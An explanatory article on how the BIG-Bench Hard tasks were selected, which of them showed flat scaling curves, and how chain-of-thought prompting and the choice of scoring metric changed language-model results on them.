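# Chain-of-thought prompting on BIG-bench tasks that did not improve with scale

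## How were the 23 hard tasks chosen, and which of them were flat?

BIG-bench is a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 language-model tasks, published in 2022. On some of its tasks, models of every size tested did no better than guessing when they had to answer at once. On several of these tasks, the largest models did much better once their prompts included worked examples and they wrote out their steps before answering.

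The main experiment, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues in 2022, used 23 BIG-bench tasks called BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They chose the tasks by filtering BIG-bench one rule at a time. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists five of the rules. The sixth rule and the number of tasks left after each rule come from an encyclopedia page, systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*, so the counts below are second-hand.

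1. From 209 task entries, drop every task with more than three subtasks. This leaves 187.
2. Drop tasks with fewer than 103 examples. Three examples go into the prompt as exemplars (solved examples placed before the question) and the test itself needs at least 100. This leaves 130.
3. Drop tasks for which BIG-bench has no score from human raters. This leaves 85.
4. Drop tasks that a program cannot mark by multiple choice or by an exact match with a stored answer. This leaves 78.
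5. Drop tasks on which the best model reported so far had beaten the average human rater. This leaves 36.
6. Read the remaining tasks and drop 13 more by hand. This leaves 23.

The first four rules select tasks that are convenient to run and mark, and have little to do with difficulty. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used four similar rules for an unrelated purpose, with stricter cut-offs of one subtask and 150 examples, and selected 57 tasks. The word "hard" in BBH comes from the fifth rule, which removed 42 of the remaining 78 tasks.

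Schaeffer and colleagues leave the sixth rule, under which 13 tasks were cut by hand, out of their summary. According to systems-analysis.ru, these tasks needed very specialised knowledge or impractically long solutions, had ambiguous wording, or seemed unsuitable for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the exemplars show intermediate steps and the model writes its own steps before it answers. Because the experimenters chose the tasks partly for how well they suited chain-of-thought prompting, the average gain on BBH is not an estimate of the gain across all tasks where models trailed people.

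Most of the remaining tasks include a random sample of 250 questions. Three smaller tasks include all their questions (187, 178 and 146). Logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects each have versions with three, five and seven objects, and each version has 250 questions. The total is 6,511 questions.

### The average human rater

The fifth rule depends on who the raters were and how well they did. BIG-bench's organisers gave the tasks to a team of people and recorded the average and best scores for each task. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the raters could search the internet while they worked. It gives the example of multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, on which the average rater scored roughly 61%, the best rater 100% and the best model around 76%, where guessing would give 25%. Under the fifth rule that task counts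 as beaten, although the model was 24 points short of the best person. No model outperformed the best rater on any task in the suite.

The average human rater scored 67.7% across the 23 BBH tasks and the best rater scored 94.4%, according to a secondary source, systems-analysis.ru. The average is a modest bar. Some unclear instructions, limited working periods, and changes to the format and content of some tasks during the exercise probably lowered it. Internet access would have raised it, at least on factual questions. The best rater's score may partly reflect luck, because raters answered only a small sample of the questions in each task.

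*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes the raters as a team of relevant experts who evaluated all BIG-bench tasks. Other evidence fits poorly with this description. The third rule removed 45 tasks because they had no rater score, so the raters seem not to have evaluated every task. Experts with a search engine would also be expected to do better than the raters' 61% on multiple-choice mythology.

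These problems are common to the field. Wei et al., in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 human baselines and judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. Most such criticism has been aimed at claims that models surpass people. But *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which critiques those claims in natural language understanding, points out that the same flaws also prevent us from concluding that people are still better, as the BBH rule requires. The ranking is probably safe for tasks where the best model scored far below the average rater, but where the two were close, a different group of raters could have moved a task into or out of BBH.

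### Falling short of people is a different thing from being flat

The fifth rule compares the best available model score with the raters' average score. It does not use the scaling curve, the plot of performance against model size or training compute. (Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes.) A task can therefore enter BBH even if accuracy climbs steadily from 30% for a small model to 80% for the largest, as long as raters average higher, say 85%. A task with a flat curve can also be excluded. This would happen if confusing instructions left every model and rater guessing, and the best model happened to score slightly higher than the raters.

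The overall scores show that not all BBH tasks were flat. With answer-only prompting, where exemplars show just a question and its answer, the largest versions of Google's PaLM and OpenAI's InstructGPT and Codex averaged between 52% and 57% on the 23 tasks. Random guessing would average about 25.7%, so the models must have scored above chance on at least some tasks. Systems-analysis.ru reports these figures from the original study.

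The labels showing which tasks were flat come from another paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (June 2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their scaling curves. (This is a different Wei from the one who reviewed human baselines.) They were looking for emergent abilities, meaning abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They labeled a task emergent if performance stayed near random up to some scale and then rose substantially above it, smoothly increasing if performance grew predictably with model size, and flat if no model did better than random. Tasks that fit none of these descriptions went into a fourth group. The appendix lists every task with its label, so readers can look up the BBH tasks there. The models it names are OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM.

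| Label | BBH tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | formal fallacies, multistep arithmetic, navigate, salient translation error detection, tracking shuffled objects, web of lies | 6 |
| Better than random, not correlated with scale | boolean expressions, dyck languages (closing open brackets), ruin names (spotting a humorous misspelling) | 3 |
| Gets worse with scale | movie recommendation | 1 |
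| Smoothly increasing | date understanding, object counting, penguins in a table, reasoning about colored objects | 4 |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | logical deduction, sports understanding, word sorting | 3 |
| Emergent with PaLM | causal judgement, disambiguation QA (what a pronoun refers to), geometric shapes, hyperbaton (adjective order), snarks (spotting sarcasm), temporal sequences | 6 |

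Performance on 13 of the 23 tasks improved with scale when the models had to answer immediately. Four improved smoothly and nine improved after a stretch near chance. They are in BBH because no model had yet passed the average human rater on them. Movie recommendation is the only task on which larger models did worse. The three uncorrelated tasks resemble the flat ones in that model size made no visible difference, but the models scored above chance on the uncorrelated tasks and only at chance on the flat ones.

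The appendix of Wei and colleagues lists 45 flat tasks, only six of which are in BBH. Flat tasks make up 26% of BBH and 21% of the 210 tasks, so selecting tasks on which models fell short of people barely raised the share of flat ones. BBH results provide no direct evidence about the other 39 flat tasks, which include sudoku, finding a checkmate in one move, and recognising handwritten digits drawn in text characters.

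### The six flat tasks

Navigate gives a list of movements and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. In a sample question that Kearns reproduces, the walker turns left, turns around, turns left again, and then takes 7, 2, 4 and 8 steps. All 21 steps go the same way, so the answer is no. There are two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, which is the chance level.

Each question in the web of lies task gives a chain of statements about who is honest and asks whether the last person tells the truth. In one example, Fidel is known to be truthful. Jerry vouches for Fidel and Vina vouches for Jerry, but Millicent calls Vina a liar, and Raymond calls Millicent a liar. To judge Raymond, one has to work out who is truthful in order. Jerry and Vina are truthful, so Millicent is lying and Raymond is truthful. The answer is yes or no, so the chance level is 50%.

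In an example of the tracking shuffled objects task, Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob, and the model must work out that Bob now has the yellow ball. This three-object version offers three answers. If the longer versions also offer one answer per object, the chance levels are 33%, 20% and 14%. The BBH score averages the three versions, so guessing would yield about 22.5%. Kearns lists only the maximum number of options, seven, which would suggest a chance level of 14% and make a model that guessed appear to beat chance.

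In multistep arithmetic, the model must evaluate an expression with several nested operations. For example, in (−5 + 9 × −4) × (4 − 7), the first bracket comes to −41 and the second to −3, so the answer is 123. One of the BBH exemplars, which Schaeffer and colleagues quote because it contains a slip, ends with this same multiplication. The model has no answer options to choose from, so the chance level is practically zero.

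The formal fallacies task tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from stated premises, often with deliberately odd content. One sample has two premises: Lesley is a close friend of Fernando, and anyone who is either Fernando's close friend or Lowell's schoolmate is also Leroy's great-grandfather. The conclusion that Lesley is Leroy's great-grandfather follows from these, so the right answer is "valid". The only other option is "invalid", so the chance level is 50%.

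Salient translation error detection differs from the others. The model sees a German sentence with a faulty English translation and has to name which of six kinds of error it contains, so guessing gives about 17%. If the German gives one year and the English another, for instance, the error concerns a numerical value. The difficulty seems to lie in comparing the two sentences closely. The model doesn't have to carry anything forward from step to step, as it does in the shuffled-objects task.

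The BBH paper classes eleven of its tasks as algorithmic, meaning that a fixed procedure solves them once the instructions are clear, and the other twelve as depending on natural language or world knowledge. Four of the six flat tasks are algorithmic. The other two, formal fallacies and the translation task, are in the language group, although formal fallacies can also be solved by a definite procedure despite its everyday wording. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern across all of BIG-bench, where tasks tagged "multi-step" were among the groups with a large share of flat curves. Visual reasoning had the largest share, with 8 flat tasks out of 13, which is unsurprising for models that work on text.

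### Options and chance

The chance level matters more on BBH than on many tests because so many of its tasks offer few answer options. Eight of the 23 tasks are binary, and by the count in systems-analysis.ru another five have at most five options, for a total of 13 (57%). Kearns's table, which covers 19 of the tasks, lists the same eight binary tasks but only three more with five options or fewer. The difference probably comes from movie recommendation and ruin names, which Kearns lists with up to six options. Movie recommendation is meant to offer four films, but in its sample question the title "Tetsuo, the Ironman" seems to have been split at the comma into two options, which could explain the higher count.

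Three of the six flat tasks are binary, and the evidence that those three are flat is less precise than it looks. On 250 yes-or-no questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so any score from 44% to 56% is compatible with guessing. A model that could answer one question in ten and guessed the rest would average 55%, which is easy to mistake for pure guessing. On multistep arithmetic, where chance is near zero, the same model would score 10%, which is clearly above chance.

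How a model's score compares with chance also depends on how the test collects answers. The leaderboard that supplied Kearns's data takes the answer letter the model gives the highest probability, so every question gets a valid answer and a model that can't do the task scores near chance. In the original BBH experiment, the models wrote their answers as text, with the options listed in the prompt. A model that wrote anything other than one of the options got no credit, so its score could fall below chance because of format alone.

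### How much weight the labels can bear

Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by eye. They say that the definition of emergence is potentially subjective, because it depends on what counts as near-random, and that any numerical rule would have required the same judgement. Two co-authors worked through the tasks together and agreed with confidence on all those they labelled emergent. They don't say whether they agreed as confidently on the flat ones. Separating "flat" from "better than random, not correlated with scale" takes the same judgement, and on a binary task, scores in the two categories can differ by only a few points.

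The curves also have few points at the largest model sizes. The paper lists eight sizes of GPT-3 and thirteen of LaMDA, but most are small by the standards of 2022. GPT-3 jumps from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion, a nearly fourteenfold increase in training compute. PaLM has three sizes, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and the last step multiplies compute almost ninefold. The rise on the six BBH tasks labelled "emergent with PaLM" is therefore measured at three points at most, and it might look more gradual if more sizes were tested.

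The models also differ in more than size. Wei and colleagues name 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. PaLM's training data and design differed from those of the other two, and the paper suggests both as possible reasons. One of the 14 is a BBH task, disambiguation QA, which would have gone into the table as flat if only GPT-3 and LaMDA had existed.

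It is easy to read too much into a flat scaling curve. Word in Context, a task from another benchmark, tests whether a model understands what a word means in its sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size in the one-exemplar setting. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture and training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different architecture as a remedy. PaLM, which kept the same general architecture, then scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters. The flat curve was accurate for the models tested, but the proposed explanation turned out to be unnecessary.

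Later data also cast doubt on treating the labels as permanent properties of the tasks. Kearns fitted a curve relating accuracy to the logarithm of parameter count on each of 19 BBH tasks, using 4,395 openly available models that chose answers without writing any steps. The fit was best for ruin names, where size accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.52), although Wei and colleagues had found that task to be one of three unrelated to scale. The fit was worst for web of lies (R² = 0.12), which agrees better with its 2022 label. The later models come from 64 architectures and vary in much besides size, so this analysis is not a rerun of the 2022 comparison.

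Wei and colleagues based the labels on results from answer-only prompting, in which a model sees a few questions paired with answers and then answers a new question in the same form. On the sample question from web of lies, the model had to answer whether Raymond tells the truth without first writing anything about Jerry, Vina or Millicent.

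## What happened when the models wrote out their steps?

In October 2022 Suzgun and colleagues tested models from three families on the BBH questions twice, once with answer-only prompting and once with chain-of-thought prompting. Each prompt began with three exemplars from the task and ended with the new question. Only the exemplars changed between the two runs.

Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the two forms with the boolean expression "not ( ( not not True ) )". The answer-only exemplar gives the question followed by "False". The chain-of-thought exemplar first recalls that brackets come before everything else and that "not" comes before "and" and "or". It then calls the inner part A, works out that A is true, substitutes this into the whole expression, and finishes with "So the answer is False." A model that has read three such solutions tends to write its own in the same form. Only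 the final answer is scored, and it has to match the stored answer exactly, so a model can reason badly and still get credit.

The experimenters wrote the exemplars by hand and made a few mistakes. One navigate exemplar puts the walker at (0, 7) after a move that ends at (0, 0), and a web of lies exemplar calls Vina "Vine" halfway through. The final answers were still correct. The experimenters confirmed the errors when Schaeffer and colleagues reported them.

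### Scores of the largest models

The main scores come from one model in each family: PaLM with 540 billion parameters, OpenAI's InstructGPT (tuned to follow instructions) and OpenAI's Codex (trained heavily on program code). When the models wrote out their steps, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17. These counts are second-hand, from Synced's news article on the paper, *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance*.

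The counts may not be gains from zero. A task got into BBH only if no model in the earlier evaluations had beaten the raters on it, but Codex or InstructGPT may have passed them on some tasks without writing any steps. Synced gives no answer-only counts to compare with, so the averages are a better guide. With answer-only prompting, the three models averaged between 52% and 57%, and Synced reports double-digit improvements for all three. If those are percentage points, every model averaged at least 62% with written steps, against 67.7% for the average rater.

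However, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 44.8% on BBH for PaLM 540B with chain-of-thought prompting, which is lower than any of the three answer-only averages. A different prompt or marking method could account for the gap.

Other runs support the higher figures. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with Codex and came close to the published accuracies on every task except word sorting. They also checked that Codex nearly always produced an answer under both prompts, so its low answer-only scores don't come from blank or unusable replies. In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which averaged 55% when it answered at once and 72% when it wrote out its steps. A version of Google's PaLM 2 tuned on code went from 49% to 61% in the same tests. The finding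 that large models of this generation scored higher on BBH when they wrote out their steps is about as well established as any in this literature.

### Web of lies at three sizes

To show that chain-of-thought prompting changes a scaling curve, researchers have to test several sizes of the same model with and without it. Higher scores in the largest models aren't enough, because those models can improve while the shape of the curve stays the same.

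Writing out the steps changed the scaling curve most clearly on web of lies. Under answer-only prompting, PaLM scored about 50% at every size. With written steps, accuracy rose from about 45% in the smallest model to about 100% in the largest. These figures are second-hand readings of the original plot. *LiveBench* (2024), a test suite that includes a harder version of the task, notes that language models were close to 100% on the original task by October 2022.

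*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) lists exact scores on every BBH task for three sizes of Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after further training on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. The tests used the original BBH prompts. On web of lies, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 51.6% when it answered directly and 49.6% when it wrote out its steps. The scores were 48.4% and 89.6% with 62 billion parameters, and 59.6% and 100% with 540 billion.

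The middle-sized model, with 62 billion parameters, got 121 of the 250 questions right when it had to answer immediately and 224 of the same questions right when it wrote out its steps first. Someone who saw only the answer-only scores at 8 and 62 billion parameters would have had no reason to expect this gain, and would probably have predicted another score near 50% for the largest model. Without writing any steps, the largest model scored 59.6%, about three standard errors above guessing, so even the answer-only curve may have started to rise at the end.

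### The other flat tasks

The table gives Flan-PaLM's accuracy, in per cent, on five of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues labelled flat. The figures for tracking shuffled objects are averages over the task's three versions.

| Task | Chance | At once, 8B | At once, 62B | At once, 540B | Steps, 8B | Steps, 62B | Steps, 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 50 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 49.6 | 89.6 | 100.0 |
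| Navigate | 50 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 78.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 32.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 22.5 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 27.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 48.9 |
| Translation error detection | 17 | 27.2 | 44.4 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 48.4 |

On the sixth task, formal fallacies, writing out steps did not consistently help the two smaller models. One scored 51.6% with steps and 49.2% without, and the other scored 48.8% with steps and 55.6% without.

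The results on multistep arithmetic and shuffled objects mostly follow the same pattern as those on web of lies. Accuracy stays near chance at every model size without steps and rises with them, but almost entirely between 62 and 540 billion parameters. If the experiment had stopped at 62 billion, accuracy on both tasks would have looked flat under both prompts. Web of lies is the only one of the six tasks on which the middle-sized model gained much from steps.

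The gains were also partial. Even with steps, the largest model got two-thirds of the arithmetic questions and about half of the shuffled-objects questions wrong. On the version with seven objects, it got only 36% right.

In this table, accuracy on translation error detection doubles from 27% to 54% as the model grows when it answers without writing out steps. Wei and colleagues labeled the task flat based on models without instruction tuning, so that extra training may explain the difference, although the prompts also differed. Writing out steps lowered the score at every model size.

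The navigate results are harder to interpret. The answer-only scores rise slowly and stay above 50%, but 50% is the right baseline only if half the correct answers are "yes". If most are "no", a model that always answered "no" would score above 50%. In tests by Tay and colleagues, which used five exemplars and no written steps, plain PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 55.3% on navigate.

Longer training, as well as size, can raise these scores. The same paper reports results for a second 62-billion-parameter model, built on a version of PaLM that Google had trained for longer. When it wrote out its steps, this model scored 17.2% on multistep arithmetic and 69.6% on navigate, compared with 1.2% and 44.4% for the ordinary 62-billion model. The two models' answer-only scores on these tasks were almost the same, so answer-only prompting would not have shown the large difference that the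 extra training made.

### A steeper curve can come from worse small models

A scaling curve gets steeper if the large model improves, and it also gets steeper if the small model deteriorates. Written steps did both.

Averaged over all of BBH, with each version of the two multi-version tasks counted separately, Flan-PaLM's answer-only accuracy was 36.2%, 47.1% and 57.8% at the three sizes, from smallest to largest. When the models wrote out their steps, accuracy was 30.5%, 44.9% and 65.8%. Accuracy therefore rose 21.6 points from the smallest model to the largest without steps and 35.3 points with them. Of the 13.7-point difference, 8.0 points come from the largest model doing better with steps and 5.7 from the smallest doing worse.

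Writing out steps can steepen a scaling curve by raising the largest model's score or by lowering the smallest model's, and the balance varies widely by task. On web of lies, nearly all the steepening comes from the largest model's improvement, because the smallest model scored about the same under both prompts. On navigate, the smallest model lost 13 points and the largest gained 11, so more than half of the steepening comes from the loss. On translation error detection, the curve is much steeper with steps than without, even though the steps lowered scores at every model size.

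The smallest model probably scored 0.0% on translation errors because it failed to write answers in a format the marking program accepts. Guessing would give 17%, so the only other explanation is that the model consistently avoided the right answer across 250 questions, which is far less likely.

A claim that chain-of-thought prompting "changed the scaling curve" should be supported by scores. The claim holds in the sense that matters for web of lies, arithmetic and shuffled objects, because the large models solved questions with the prompting that they had failed without it.

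### How many points are on the curves

Each PaLM curve here has only three points, like the curves behind the 2022 labels. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the training compute for each model. The 8-billion-parameter model took 37 zettaFLOPs (one zettaFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations), the 62-billion model 290, and the 540-billion model 2,530. These gaps are too wide to show whether accuracy on shuffled objects climbs gradually after 62 billion parameters or jumps at some point.

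The other evidence on scale comes from OpenAI's series of models, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci. OpenAI didn't publish their sizes, so only their order is known. Li and colleagues tested this series on BBH and found that written steps helped only the largest of the four, which agrees with the PaLM results. However, the largest model was text-davinci-003, a later release than the three smaller ones, which were all version 001. Part of its advantage may therefore come from newer training methods.

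Codex had the best scores of the three models in the original experiment, but those scores come from a single version of Codex, so they can't show how performance changes with scale. Comparing the three model families doesn't show a clear trend with scale either, because PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, beat the raters on the fewest tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that models reason better after heavy training on code, which could explain why Codex scored highest.

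### Small models did not gain

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the method and tested it mainly on school mathematics, had already found that written steps brought gains only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that didn't make sense. PaLM with 540 billion parameters avoided many of the errors that the 62-billion-parameter version made by leaving out a step or misunderstanding the question.

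BBH averages for other instruction-tuned models show the same thing. According to a model page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, writing out steps lowered the average from 45.3% to 41.4% for Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, from 45.9% to 42.7% for Flan-UL2 with 20 billion, and from 47.5% to 44.9% for Flan-PaLM with 62 billion. It raised the average from 57.9% to 66.3% for the largest Flan-PaLM. Three of the four Flan-PaLM figures differ from those in the symbol-tuning paper, but by no more than half a point.

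Part of the loss in small models may come from relying on a single chain of steps. Yi Tay's *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, a blog post about the 20-billion-parameter model, describes a side experiment with self-consistency, which samples several chains and keeps the most common final answer. This method improved the chain-of-thought score by a relative 6% and put it 3% above direct prompting. Tay did not pursue the experiment further, so the result is only suggestive.

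The threshold of about 100 billion parameters doesn't hold for every task. Flan-PaLM gained 41 points on web of lies with only 62 billion parameters. Each step in that task only requires working out whether one statement keeps or flips a truth value, and a model may need less capacity to do this correctly than to do arithmetic with nested brackets.

### Where steps did little or did harm

Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the original results and found that Codex's high average came from large gains on the algorithmic tasks. On the tasks that depend on language or world knowledge, Codex improved little and sometimes did worse.

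The largest Flan-PaLM shows a similar split, with exceptions on both sides. Its biggest gains were on web of lies (40 points), object counting (33), multistep arithmetic (32) and shuffled objects (22). Reasoning about colored objects, temporal sequences and penguins in a table each gained 12 to 15 points. But word sorting, which is also algorithmic, gained only 2 points, logical deduction gained less than 1, and boolean expressions lost almost 7.

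Wei and colleagues had labelled object counting smoothly increasing, not flat. It gained as much from written steps as multistep arithmetic did, so a large gain does not show that a task had been flat before. Each of these tasks has a procedure that one can carry out item by item.

Most of the losses were on tasks that require a judgement about language. Accuracy fell from 80.8% to 63.2% on ruin names (humorous misspellings), from 76.0% to 64.8% on disambiguation QA (pronouns), and from 83.1% to 75.8% on snarks (sarcasm).

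Two of these losses became gains after further training. The symbol-tuning paper also tested the largest model after a short extra round of training in which arbitrary symbols replaced the usual answer labels. Writing out steps then raised the score by about 5 points on disambiguation QA and almost 6 on snarks, but still lowered it by 23 on ruin names. The evidence that writing out steps hurts is therefore good for ruin names and weak for the other two tasks.

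### Flat curves also moved without written steps

Tay and colleagues trained PaLM a little further on the same kind of text, but with a different objective, and called the result U-PaLM. Part of the time, the model had to fill in missing stretches of text and could process the whole input in both directions, whereas ordinary PaLM processes text only from left to right. At 540 billion parameters, this added about 0.16% to the training compute.

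The researchers then tested U-PaLM on BIG-bench tasks without written steps. The largest U-PaLM scored 67.0% on navigate, where PaLM scored 55.3%, and 86.1% on snarks, where PaLM scored 69.1%. On navigate and geometric shapes, U-PaLM with only 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion. The researchers suggest that reading the input in both directions suits these two tasks, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

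The flat curve on navigate was specific to ordinary PaLM and similar models under one prompt. Either written steps or a small change in training was enough to shift it. But U-PaLM still answered only 67% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, which is far from solving the task.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In a companion test, Wei, Kim and colleagues used the winning entries of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11, according to *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). The tasks are easy for people, and human checkers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the sampled questions in every winning task.

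The researchers tested PaLM at four sizes, adding a model with 1 billion parameters to the usual three. With the contest's own prompts, accuracy kept falling as the models grew on only four of the eleven tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. The researchers then compared one-exemplar prompts with and without written steps on the ten tasks that they could score by accuracy. The table shows accuracy on seven of them, in per cent.

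| Task | No steps: 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Steps: 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| Into the Unknown | 52.2 | 50.8 | 28.4 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 54.6 | 60.4 | 83.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 54.0 | 14.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 54.9 | 56.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Redefine | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
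| Pattern Matching Suppression | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 78.4 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Sig Figs | 40.2 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 72.8 | 31.6 | 37.2 | 14.2 | 32.5 |

Negation QA consists of ordinary quiz questions with the word "not" inserted. Without steps, the 62-billion-parameter model did worse than the two smaller ones, apparently because it gave the correct answer to the original question. With steps, accuracy held steady and then climbed to 89% as model size increased. Results on Into the Unknown, which asks which of two facts would help to answer a question, changed in much the same way.

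The paper reports that four tasks moved to positive scaling, meaning that accuracy rises with model size, but its text and full results differ on which four. The text lists Negation QA, Into the Unknown, Redefine and Pattern Matching Suppression, in which the model has to break a repeating pattern. In the full results, however, accuracy on Pattern Matching Suppression falls from 87% at 8 billion parameters to 42% at 62 billion. The full results instead label Hindsight Neglect as positive. In that task, the model judges from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of the outcome.

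In the Redefine task, a familiar symbol is given a new meaning, such as π standing for 462, and the model must answer a question that depends on it. The task moved to positive scaling when models wrote out their steps, but little of that change came from better reasoning. The largest model gained 6 points while the smallest lost more than 21, and Wei, Kim and colleagues attribute the rising curve to the smaller models' losses.

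On Modus Tollens, by contrast, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy, but accuracy did not rise with model size. The model is told that P implies Q and that Q is false, and has to accept that P is false. With steps, all four sizes scored above 99%. This may not mean that even the 1-billion-parameter model already had the capability, because without steps, accuracy dropped from 100% to 0% between the two smallest models. That could happen if every question had the same correct answer and each model chose the same option every time. If so, the worked exemplar may only have shifted all the models towards the right option.

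Writing out its steps also lowered the largest model's score on Sig Figs from 72.8% to 32.5%. This task requires rounding a number to a given count of significant figures.

The scoring also differed between the two conditions. Without steps, the researchers took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability, so every question got a valid answer. With steps, the model had to write out its answer and got credit only for an exact match. The switch hurt the 1-billion-parameter model most. On Resisting Correction, where the task is to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes, it scored 96.1% without steps and 0.8% with them.

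## Could the scoring rule explain the flat curves?

BBH scoring is all-or-nothing, so a nearly correct answer earns no credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such a metric can make steady improvement look like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. They were writing about emergent abilities, where the jump has already happened, but their argument also applies to a flat task if every model tested so far is still on the flat stretch.

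### How a metric can flatten a curve

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a correct answer is n tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then it gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ. The table lists pⁿ for n = 5.

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Chance of a perfect answer (p⁵) | Perfect answers expected in 250 | Wrong tokens expected per answer |
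|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 19 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 82 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 193 | 0.25 |

Raising p from 0.60 to 0.95 lifts the score from 0.08 to 0.77. A rise from 0.10 to 0.40 is nearly as large, but it adds only about three correct answers in 250, so the task would look flat on a plot. The last column approximates token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. This distance falls steadily as p rises, so the early progress is visible.

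Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that errors on different tokens aren't independent. They use the formula to show what shape of curve to expect.

If n counts the tokens in the answer, the formula explains little about most of the flat BBH tasks. Five of the six have short, fixed answers such as "yes", "valid" or an option letter, so errors have hardly any tokens over which to add up. For these tasks, the argument has to rest on a cut-off in the scoring. Multiple-choice scoring often gives a point when the right option has the highest probability, and it ignores how far that probability is above or below those of the other options.

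Three imaginary models answer a yes-or-no task. Each model gives the right answer one probability on half of the questions and another probability on the other half.

| Model | Right answer's probability, first half | Second half | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% | 1.20 |
| Larger, less confident | 0.45 | 0.55 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Larger, better informed | 0.45 | 0.90 | 50% | 0.45 |

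The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better. All three models have an accuracy of 50%, because they give the right answer a probability below one half on the first half of the questions and above one half on the second. The third model has still made progress, because it has almost stopped preferring the wrong answer on the first half. The second model has only become less confident. Its loss is about 0.69, which a model would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.50. A falling loss can therefore mean that a model is learning the task, or only that it is making its wrong guesses with less confidence.

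Errors can also add up over steps that the model never writes. In the web of lies example, judging Raymond takes four successive judgements, and each mistake flips the conclusion, so two mistakes cancel out. If each judgement is right with probability p, independently of the others, the final answer is right with probability (1 + (2p − 1)⁴)/2. Raising p from 0.60 to 0.75 increases accuracy only from 50.1% to 53.1%, which is too close to chance to distinguish from guessing with 250 questions. At p = 0.95, accuracy is 83%.

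Switching to a continuous metric might not reveal this kind of progress, because a model that makes a mistake early in the chain may assign almost no probability to the correct answer. Detecting the progress would require scoring the intermediate judgements, which the model doesn't write out under answer-only prompting. The calculation also assumes that the model makes these judgements internally, which its final answers can't confirm.

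### How good is the evidence for the argument?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size when the target was four or five digits long, but the improvement was gradual when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were above chance on accuracy, so the apparent zero scores had come partly from using too few questions.

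Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the plot for the larger test set has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Both objections are fair, though the first matters less if the question is whether smaller models had learned part of the procedure, because a model would rarely get three digits out of four right by luck.

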